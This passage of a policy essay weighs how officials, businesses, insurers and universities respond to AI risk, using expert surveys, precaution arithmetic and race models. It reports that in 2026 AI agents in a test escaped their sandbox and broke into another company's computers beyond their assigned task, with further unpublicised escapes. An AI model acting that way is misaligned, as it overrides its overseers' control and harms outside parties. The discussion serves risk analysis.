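The other prominent doubter is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called the incidents of 2026 "totally preventable" failures of design and supervision. He said OpenAI's agents had done what their developers asked, and he blamed the "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments that should have contained them. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objected to the word "rogue" because it humanises the agents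 and hides the practical issues.

LeCun also doubts the warnings because he thinks the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. He considers language models, which learn mainly from text, a slow route to human-level AI. If he is right about that, the companies now issuing warnings are not close to building what they warn about, and engineers would have time to make AI safe as they made aircraft safe, by fixing faults as they appeared.

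### Replies to the doubters

The intrusion at Hugging Face is a problem for the argument that nobody gives power to unproven systems. During a test, OpenAI's agents gained access to another company's computers, though no customer had adopted the agents and no manager had granted them that access. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this is how a normal technology behaves, since the fault was discovered while the damage was still small, but that answer depends on the next failure also being small.

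The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economics but rejects their view of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks whether AI is normal at all. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe his objection, AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, so governments may have to keep some products off the market. A hospital can strengthen its network against known kinds of attack, but it is much harder to prepare for an ability that nobody has found yet. The post *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be true but doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

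LeCun's statement that the agents did as they were told is only partly right. The attack on Hugging Face was not part of their assigned task, as Business Today's *AI safety warning* pointed out. The agents pursued their goal in the test by means that OpenAI did not intend. Researchers who worry about loss of control have long described this problem, which can arise even if a system has no urge to dominate anyone.

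Companies may also fail to prevent accidents that are preventable. OpenAI's agents escaped its control several times besides the Hugging Face attack, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), and outside researchers said that the company had known of further incidents and kept quiet. Repeated containment failures at one of the richest AI companies in the world suggest that such mistakes are routine. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the phrase "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied nuclear plants and chemical works. Perrow argued that when a system's parts interact in complicated ways, and faster than people can intervene, serious accidents will occasionally happen even though each fault looks avoidable afterwards.

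On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about AI containment. They asked for an international body to set standards for AI models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public. They also wrote that new frontier models should start out physically disconnected from outside networks, with independent oversight, because voluntary commitments were not enough. Hinton and Bengio signed the letter, but LeCun did not, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

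Yet the letter asked mainly for better sandboxes. Someone who accepts LeCun's account of the incidents and thinks extinction a fantasy still has good reason to support it, just as people support building codes without expecting the world to end. LeCun objects to regulation because he fears regulatory capture more than extinction, as De Agostini (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. He expects large companies to use safety rules against smaller rivals. That is a serious concern about who would write the standards, but the sandboxes are still leaky.

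Each camp questions the other's motives. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 LeCun told an audience to ignore AI chief executives who predict mass unemployment, because they have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. LeCun has an interest too, since his company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion to develop an alternative to language models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). An official who discounted everyone with money at stake would be left with few experts on either side.

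### What surveys of researchers found

Officials who doubt the warnings can find experts who agree with them, but those experts do not represent the whole profession. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

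These are opinions about an event with no precedent, and two questions with similar meanings got very different answers. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the date for a 50% chance of full automation of every occupation at 2116. About 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey was also done in 2023, before the incidents and the more capable models of 2026.

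More researchers share LeCun's doubts about current methods than his view on extinction. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce general AI. A researcher can hold that view and still worry about AI risk if they think a new approach might come soon.

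Inattention may explain some of the experts' doubt. In a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This is one of the main arguments for expecting loss of control, and it does not depend on machines inheriting an urge to dominate. Experts who have never heard of it have not rejected it, though some might if they examined it. About three-quarters of the sample still agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

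A minister who consulted this profession in good faith would conclude that disaster has a small but substantial probability, and that the profession's members disagree widely about it and have no agreed method of settling the disagreement. That justifies doubt about any particular forecast, but it gives less support to the near-certainty of safety that some politicians have expressed.

### Growth, China and the AI Act

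President Trump has both doubted the risk and cited competing interests. In September 2026, when reporters asked him about extinction, he said he had no such concern, and he later said people were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Formosa Deportiva, *Too little, too late*). He offered no assessment to support this view. He also said on 10 September that America would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win at AI (Cyprus Mail). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, and argued that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He said more restrictions could cause the country to lose its lead over China (Scripps News).

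Bessent went further, saying that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Someone who believes this has to weigh evidence about loss of control against the prospect of losing to China, which they see as an equal catastrophe. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that neither country gains from a system that nobody controls. He is right about the outcome, but each government may still fear that its own restraint would let the other pull ahead. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives a commercial example of the same pressure, in which Boeing hurried to catch up with Airbus and concealed the limitations of its 737 Max.

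A government that cared only about racing China would accept limits on AI if China did the same, whereas one that thought the danger imaginary would see no point in a deal. The evidence about the Trump administration is mixed. It preferred a voluntary White House accord to a law, which fits either motive. It also blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests, then lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA. Officials who were certain that nothing could go wrong would have had little reason to allow the tests.

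Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, has considered the risk of losing control of AI and accepts that it is serious, but thinks existing law is adequate. In August 2026 she said that the EU considered loss of control one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). On 9 October she told a reporter that the EU's AI Act was entirely sufficient to deal with it (Foo, *La responsable européenne des technologies estime que l'Union est « bien armée »*). She pointed out that the act covers a model's whole life cycle and that a panel of 60 scientists advises the regulators.

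Her officials have used that law to send questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, and questions about copyright to about 20 more, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Virkkunen also said that competition might lead companies to release products without enough testing, and that some developers had been unable to control their own services. The act might not have stopped the July intrusion, which happened in an American company's internal test. Letters asking for information can expose weak safeguards, but they can hardly contain an agent that has already escaped. Virkkunen also has aims other than safety, and she called the faster development of European models the most important thing.

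Growth is the aim governments share most widely. In the parliamentary debates on work that Chueri and Törnberg studied, speakers proposed promoting AI more than twice as often as restricting it. This is a respectable position, because a politician who slows a technology that would have improved hospitals or raised wages does real harm, even though the people who would have benefited may never know it.

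### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies also pay to influence these choices. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, nearly seven times the $260,000 it spent in 2023, as MIT Technology Review reported in January 2025. TechCrunch put Anthropic's spending at $720,000 in 2024, up from $280,000. Meta, which also lobbies on many subjects other than AI, spent over $24 million that year, according to its disclosures.

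Election spending is larger. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. The two sides fought over Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill that would make AI developers disclose their safety protocols (*AI News Digest* (2026)). Safety campaigns without corporate backing have far less money. Irreplaceable, for example, has $1 million or more.

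These sums do not prove that money caused the weak response. Congress also passed no law on advanced AI in 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic spent little on lobbying. In the midterms, groups that favoured faster development struggled to turn their money into victories. Donors can also change their minds. In November 2026 Brockman proposed a limit on superintelligence, which was not what Leading the Future set out to achieve.

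Still, blocking a law is easier than passing one. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy disputes in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the richer side did not reliably win, but existing policy usually survived. A company that opposes AI regulation needs only one committee chair or a few senators to delay it. Critics of these companies would have a stronger case if they could show that legislators changed position after receiving money, since companies may have given to legislators who already agreed with them.

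### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule helps to separate disagreement from neglect. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the fraction by which a precaution reduces the chance, and *C* the precaution's cost. The precaution pays for itself, on average, when

*r × p × L > C*, or equivalently *p > C ÷ (r × L)*.

Suppose AI will eventually make a country 1% richer, so that delaying it by a year costs 1% of a year's income. Suppose also that a catastrophe would destroy a whole year's income, which is 100 times as much, and that the delay would halve the chance of one. The delay is then worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2%.

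On these figures, someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' median of 5% would act, while LeCun, who puts the chance near zero, would not. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25% for very bad scenarios is far above the threshold, though he and LeCun may mean different outcomes. People who agree on 5% can still disagree about what to do.

| What the person believes | Cost | Loss | Reduction | Threshold | Act at 5%? |
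|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting figures | 1 | 100 | 50% | 2% | Yes |
| Delay would cost far more growth | 5 | 100 | 50% | 10% | No |
| The disaster would be limited and society would recover | 1 | 10 | 50% | 20% | No |
| Restrictions leak, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10% | No |
| Extinction would also cost all future generations | 1 | 10,000 | 50% | 0.02% | Yes |

Rivalry with China adds another possible loss. At 5%, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 2.5 and imposes a loss of 1, for a net gain of 1.5. If a Chinese lead would also mean a loss of 100, as Bessent's remark implies, a precaution that made that lead just 1.5 percentage points more likely would cancel the gain. A president who believes this might reject a slowdown while taking loss of control seriously.

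People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can still support precautions because they expect smaller disasters. In the Cyprus Mail, Gwynne Dyer called the risk of actual extinction "vanishingly small" but supported slowing down because AI could easily cause lesser catastrophes. A 30% chance of losing 10 is a larger expected loss than a 1% chance of losing 100, so it can justify a precaution that the less likely loss does not.

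The rule can also justify a good-faith decision to wait. Suppose the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and a year of research would settle which. Acting now yields an average net gain of 1.5. Waiting, then acting only if the answer is 9%, yields a gain of 3.5 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 1.75. Waiting is therefore slightly better, provided that the catastrophe does not come first and somebody does the research. It becomes worse than acting now if a year's delay makes the precaution more than about a ninth less effective. Campaigners who think AI will soon be too advanced to restrain are in effect arguing that delay would make precautions less effective.

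Officials don't have to use these exact numbers, and an average is a poor guide when one possible outcome is the end of the country. But an official who has considered the risk should be able to say roughly which input makes the answer no. Virkkunen would presumably say that the EU has already borne the cost and reduced the risk through the AI Act. Trump has named two inputs, the chance and the harm from losing to China. An official who cannot name any is more likely to be inattentive than either of them.

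### Are ignored experts usually right?

Campaigners often cite past cases in which officials dismissed a scientist who turned out to be right. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, fits this pattern. In June 1988 he told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Temperatures kept rising as he expected, although his middle projection was too high, largely because some greenhouse gases increased more slowly than he had assumed. Congress did not pass a major climate law until 2022.

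Competing interests also contributed to the delay in acting on climate change. In 1997 the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, including China, or that seriously harmed the American economy. The senators had heard the warning about climate change, but many were unwilling to pay to address it while a competitor did not. Trump makes a similar argument about AI.

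In 1976, by contrast, the US government acted on expert warnings of a swine flu pandemic that never came. That February a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed that it had infected others at the base. Leading experts advised a national vaccination programme. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to fund it, and about 45 million Americans were vaccinated that autumn. The government stopped the programme in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it.

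That outcome does not make Ford's decision foolish. A 5% chance of another 1918 would have justified a good deal of spending, and the rule above applies to what he could know in March. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), made the sharper criticism that officials had decided to make the vaccine and give it to everybody in a single decision, when they could have stored it and waited for a second outbreak. The researchers who asked in 2024 for AI rules that take effect only at a given capability had a similar idea.

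Hansen had decades of temperature records and a well-understood physical mechanism, while the flu experts had one outbreak and an alarming precedent. The evidence behind warnings about AI partly resembles both. The escapes of 2026 are on record, and researchers can measure how often models misbehave in tests. But the claim that such behavior could lead to human extinction relies on argument, as did the flu experts' claim that the Fort Dix outbreak could become another 1918.

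Two cases are too few to show which kind of warning is more common, and the cases people remember are a poor sample because what people remember depends partly on what officials did.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials acted** | Little happens, and people wonder whether the fuss was necessary, as with the computer faults expected in 2000 | People remember the cost if it was large, as with swine flu |
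| **Officials did nothing** | A disaster follows, and journalists find the expert who predicted it | Nothing happens, and almost everybody forgets |

The swine flu affair is famous because the government acted. If Ford had done nothing, few people today would know that anyone had warned him.

Richard Clarke, who had warned the White House about al-Qaeda before 2001, wrote *Warnings* (2017) with R. P. Eddy about people who foresaw disasters. The book covers past cases, including Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and warnings that were still unresolved, including Hansen's on rising seas and Eliezer Yudkowsky's on superintelligence. The past cases can help identify what good warnings have in common, but they don't show what share of ignored experts prove right, because Clarke and Eddy started from disasters. Estimating that share would require listing warnings when experts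 issue them, including unremarkable ones, and checking decades later how many were right.

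## How seriously do businesses take AI risk, and why?

Most businesses take seriously the AI dangers that would cost them money, such as lawsuits, cyberattacks and embarrassing errors. They say little about catastrophes that would mostly harm other people. Frontier developers are the exception. Several of their leaders publicly warn of catastrophe while their companies train more capable models.

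### What companies that use AI tell their shareholders

Companies listed on American stock exchanges describe the main risks to their business in an annual filing, Form 10-K. In 2023, 12% of the large companies in the S&P 500 index reported AI as a material risk, meaning one that could matter to an investor. That figure had risen to 72% by August 2025, according to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), and to 83% by that December, according to its *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). Large European companies also began to report AI risks much more often after 2023 (The Conference Board, 2026).

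The Conference Board broke down the August count by subject. About 38% of these companies mentioned harm to their reputation and 20% mentioned cybersecurity. The table lists the most common specific concerns.

| Concern | Companies in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| AI projects that fail or disappoint, hurting the company's reputation | 45 |
| Mistakes by AI in front of customers | 42 |
| New or changing regulation | 41 |
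| Cyberattacks that AI makes larger or more sophisticated | 40 |
| Mishandled personal data, hurting the company's reputation | 24 |
| Disputes over copyright, trade secrets and other intellectual property | 24 |

None of the published categories covers loss of control or a national-scale disaster. The closest is uncertainty about who is liable when autonomous AI systems cause harm, part of a group of legal risks that only six companies raised.

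A warning in a filing is weak evidence that a company takes AI risk seriously, because disclosing a danger makes it harder for shareholders to sue the company for hiding it. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) describes the drafting of such warnings as "inherently defensive". The jump from 12% to 83% may show only that legal departments noticed AI. The lack of warnings about catastrophe is also weak evidence that companies dismiss it, because American securities rules discourage them from listing generic risks that would apply to any business, as the end of civilisation would. The filings also predate the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, and most large companies will not file their next annual reports until early 2027.

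The actions of boards of directors are better evidence, since their time is scarce. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) reports that the shareholder adviser ISS reviewed more than 3,000 American companies and found that only 245, or about 8%, disclosed any board oversight of AI. Some boards presumably oversee AI without disclosing it. The share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed expertise in AI rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while the share with disclosed expertise in cybersecurity rose from 15% to 27%. The Conference Board also surveyed 130 executives, of whom 23% considered their board highly fluent in AI.

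A board that often discusses AI may still spend little time on its dangers. In a survey of 772 board members, 26% said their board discussed AI at every meeting. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) recommends this practice because companies whose boards do so report better returns on their investment in AI.

### How executives rank AI among other dangers

The insurer Allianz (2026) asks companies every year which risks concern them most. In its survey for 2026, 32% of respondents chose AI, which ranked second behind cyber incidents and had never before ranked above tenth. But Allianz listed implementation problems, liability and misinformation as examples of AI risk, and respondents mostly had in mind failed systems, legal penalties and damage to their brands. An executive worried about superintelligence would have chosen the same option as one worried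 about a faulty chatbot. When asked about AI's effect on their own industry, 44% saw more benefit than risk and 19% saw the reverse.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* surveyed more than 1,300 people, of whom 38% worked in business. Respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" eighth among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 30th out of 33 for severity over two years, and fifth for severity over ten. The 2026 ranking came from a different type of question from the other two. Each person chose a single risk, and 4% choosing AI was enough to rank it eighth. For the longer periods, everyone scored every risk, so a worried minority had less influence.

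The World Economic Forum took the low two-year ranking to mean that respondents saw harm from AI as fairly distant, or as part of other dangers such as war and misinformation. Its own chapter on AI goes further than most corporate filings, calling loss of control "the ultimate threat to societies" and describing how power might pass gradually to AI systems even without a sudden leap in their abilities. But the chapter's advice begins with retraining workers, and the Forum discusses jobs at much greater length than loss of control. In a separate survey, executives ranked AI as the leading national risk in three countries and among the top five in 20.

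Businesses can react faster when the danger threatens them directly. In August 2026 the banks Citi and Capital One joined AI developers and security firms in a letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, the signatories thought defenders might have only months to prepare, and wanted every organisation to repair or replace vulnerable systems. Such attacks are a serious AI risk because they could shut down hospitals. Banks have more reason to pay to prevent them than to prevent other AI risks, because they may be the victims.

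### What insurers exclude

Until recently, most business insurance did not mention AI. If a restaurant's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a dish contained no nuts, and the customer fell ill, the restaurant's general liability policy would probably have paid, because nothing in the policy excluded the claim. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and according to the law firm Fenwick, they are now trying to end the ambiguity.

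In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation. The other two remove parts of this cover (Insurance Journal, 2026). An insurer that wants to use an exclusion files it with state regulators and adds it when a business renews its policy. The business would then have to pay compensation for any excluded harm itself.

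Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including computer code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition probably covers an AI agent that hacks another company, though courts have not yet interpreted the wording.

The insurer Berkley wrote a wider exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It covers almost any claim connected with the use or development of AI, including a company's own AI procedures. Directors could therefore be uninsured if shareholders sue them for supervising AI badly. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions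 yet. Alana McMullin, a lawyer, told Insurance Journal that she has seen a growing number of insurers file to use the ISO forms. Nobody knows how many customers have lost cover, and Insurance News expected the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication.

An AI exclusion in a policy shows that the insurer has noticed AI, but the insurer may be responding to ordinary lawsuits. AI-related cases rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, and the most common claims concerned patents, copyright and privacy.

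Insurers also have a good reason to fear AI in particular, because many customers rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and very rarely more than $130 million. If all the companies use one model that fails everywhere at once or not at all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer now has to keep $10 billion available or risk bankruptcy. Refusing to cover such a loss can be a careful response to a catastrophic risk.

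But refusing coverage does not make the catastrophe less likely. It moves the cost to the policyholder, and then to the victims if the policyholder cannot pay. An uninsured company might become more careful, or it might never read the exclusion. Insurance reduces harm more reliably when insurers charge less to customers who take precautions, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. Some firms are trying this with AI. The start-up Armilla, working with Lloyd's of London, sells policies that expressly cover AI failures, according to The National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Inspecting customers' systems would be a sign that insurers are paying attention to AI risk. Other existing policies may still pay. For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance might cover the failure of a logistics platform that disrupts a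 supply chain.

### What investors have said

Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater, who predicted that nobody would act until AI killed people, had made a case for regulation before the alarm of September 2026. In Bridgewater's *A Critical Time for AI* (2026), recorded on 28 July, he argued that more capable models bring greater safety risks. In September he proposed regulating the companies with the most computing power the way the largest banks are regulated, which face closer supervision because their failure would hurt everybody. According to Bridgewater, he and its chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, argued for regulation again in The Economist in October.

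The stock market reacted more to the prospect of a slowdown than to the danger of AI. Shares in SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2% on 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and shares in Asian chipmakers also fell (The Free Press Journal's *AI Stocks Tumble In Asian Markets After Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Warn*). Shareholders can lose money from a slowdown within a day, while any loss they expect from a catastrophe would come at an unknown date, and they may hope to have sold by then.

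### Why a company may spend too little on safety

A company has the right incentive to prevent an accident if it will pay for all the harm. The incentive is too weak when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, because a court cannot collect more than that. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment proof problem in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. A precaution that costs $10 billion and halves the chance of disaster would prevent $50 billion of expected damage to society, five times its cost. But it would save the developer only $2.5 billion, so a developer that considered only its own finances would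 not pay for it.

The problem would disappear for accidents causing $500 billion of damage or less if the courts made the developer pay for all of it, because the developer's interests would then match everyone else's. This is consistent with corporate filings, which list many risks that a company could survive and would have to pay for. It also explains why some economists favour compulsory insurance for dangerous activities, since an insurer can pay more than the company owns. Insurance policies that exclude AI risks undermine that remedy.

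Human extinction differs from other harms because the developer's managers and shareholders would die along with everyone else. This gives them a very strong personal reason to avoid it, even without the threat of legal liability, but a rival might still cause it.

### Two developers that would both prefer to slow down

Suppose two developers, A and B, are competing for a market worth 10. Each can slow down to make its models safer, or race. If they move at the same pace, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. But each company that races also makes a serious accident more likely, at an average cost of 2 to each company.

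| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever company B does, company A gains 4 in sales by racing and loses only 2 from the extra danger. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have got 5 each by slowing down together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither company is reckless or badly informed.

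A law can change the result. If the government fined each company 3 for racing, A would get 4 by racing alone, less than the 5 it gets when both slow down. A would also do better to slow down if B raced. This is why a company might sincerely ask for rules that it won't adopt alone. But the fine has to apply to both companies. If B is in a country that doesn't impose it, A slows down and B wins the market. That fear is behind much of the American argument about China.

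AI developers face pressure not to slow down. The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for a deliberate industry-wide slowdown, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. OpenAI complained of losing ground when it paused training. Spending adds to the pressure. Jensen forecast in a note to clients that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would invest $650 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, and wrote of an "existential pressure" to invest as fast as possible.

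The table leaves out some factors that make cooperation easier. Companies choose again every few months, so each can slow down for as long as the other does, if it can check that the other is doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators, who might make such checks possible. A company will also sometimes slow down alone, at least briefly. In November, Anthropic decided to delay a training run by at least six weeks.

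### How a developer can warn of catastrophe and keep building

In 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman remarked that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Anthropic has offered a more serious defence of building AI despite the danger. It argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models, so a company that wants to do it needs access to them. Its leaders also argue that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, and that it is better for careful developers to lead than careless ones.

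This reasoning is consistent, and a person could hold it in good faith while believing the technology may kill everyone. Its weak point is the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway. Every developer can say this about the others, and each new competitor makes it more likely to be true. A careful company that joins the race may also speed up its rivals, in which case its better safety work has to make up for everyone having less time to prepare.

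The payoff table shows when this defence holds. A does better by racing only because the extra danger lowers its payoff by 2, which is less than the 4 it gains in sales. If A believed that the danger from its own racing would lower its payoff by 5, it would do better to slow down even if B raced (−1 rather than −2). A developer that warns of extinction and builds anyway must therefore think that its own contribution to the danger is small, or that its presence makes AI safer on balance. Either belief might be right, but each is about that particular company, so evidence that AI in general is dangerous does not support it.

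### Are the warnings marketing?

AP asked in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) what the companies had to gain from their warnings. One answer from critics is that describing a product as dangerous enough to end the world makes it sound worth buying. Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the American housing crash of 2008, dismissed the September warnings as "hype and puffery" and linked them to worries about slowing growth. Another answer is that the companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, accused them of wanting to form a cartel. The investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily reported in *The Black Box Problem* (2026) that researchers at Trinity College Dublin had listed 27 ways in which large AI companies shape their own regulation, including exaggerating the technology's dangers.

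Marketing is the weaker explanation for what happened in 2026. A company that wants to impress customers can describe remote and glamorous dangers. It has less reason to publicise that its agents broke into another firm, or to ask that the government be able to block its next product. The newsletter's author had once mocked Anthropic for crying wolf, but came to think that the incidents of 2026 had changed the evidence. The fall in AI shares after Amodei's essay also counts against the idea that such warnings are simply good for business, though only slightly, because the losses reported that day fell on investors and suppliers rather than on Anthropic.

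The suspicion that AI companies support regulation to hold back competitors is harder to answer, because a company that sincerely worries about AI risk could still prefer rules that suit it. A proposal's likely effect on competitors is easier to judge from its details than from the company's motives. For example, rules that apply only to the largest models would do little to keep small firms out.

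A company's motive for giving a warning does not determine whether the warning is true. Makers of nicotine gum had a financial interest in saying that smoking causes cancer, just as tobacco companies had one in denying it. People who distrust AI developers can instead look at independent evidence, such as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, or at the views of academics with no AI company to promote.

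### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a four-sentence statement warning that AI might become "radically more powerful" within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). AP's *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026) reported that the statement mentioned both large-scale job losses and big gains in living standards.

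The statement asked rather little of businesses. It called on economists, policymakers and "technology leaders" to study the economics of powerful AI and to build incentives, guardrails and institutions that would make AI complement people. *We Must Act Now* (2026), by the law firm CMS, read this as a call for businesses in general to prepare, but the statement set no standard for companies to meet. It was also about economic disruption, which an employer could address by retraining every worker without doing anything about loss of control.

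Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, as did Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Anton Korinek, one of the four organisers, was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. He said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Silicon Canals pointed out that the signatures of people who work at AI companies did not commit the companies to anything.

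Support soon grew to nearly 1,800 endorsements, according to Forbes (2026). The day after publication, House Democrats held a listening session on AI policy, which they had probably planned already. A business that turned to economists for advice would have found them divided over how AI would affect jobs. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who had long doubted that AI would do much for productivity, told Guggenheim (*AI’s Economic Reckoning*, 2026) that AI was likely to displace 10% of jobs within a decade. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, half had expected no net change in the number of jobs, five had expected losses and three had expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

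## How seriously do universities take AI risk, and why?

Universities employ many of the scientists who warn about AI risk, including Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Academic research on AI safety has grown quickly since 2020 but is still a small part of AI research. Most universities' rules on AI cover how students and staff may use chatbots.

A university that took AI risk seriously would hire and promote people who study it. It would teach computer science students how advanced AI can fail, as engineering students learn why bridges collapse, and offer officials advice from experts who do not depend on AI companies. But no one person at a university decides all of this. Professors choose their own topics, departments choose whom to hire, and outside funders pay for much of the work. A university president who feared losing control of AI could therefore do less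 about it than a government minister or the head of a company.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities of anxieties" about that future. One group considered near-term problems, a second considered more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third considered law and ethics. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

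*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The group on long-term outcomes suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. It also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could better judge its likelihood. The group was thus ready to reassure the public before anyone had done the work that might have justified doing so.

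Biologists had also met at Asilomar, in 1975, to discuss the dangers of their work during a pause in some genetic engineering experiments. Horvitz and Selman thought AI was very different, because biologists had faced sudden advances while AI scientists openly called their progress disappointing. Slow progress in AI was part of the reason for the panel's calm, as it was for the calm tone of the White House report in 2016.

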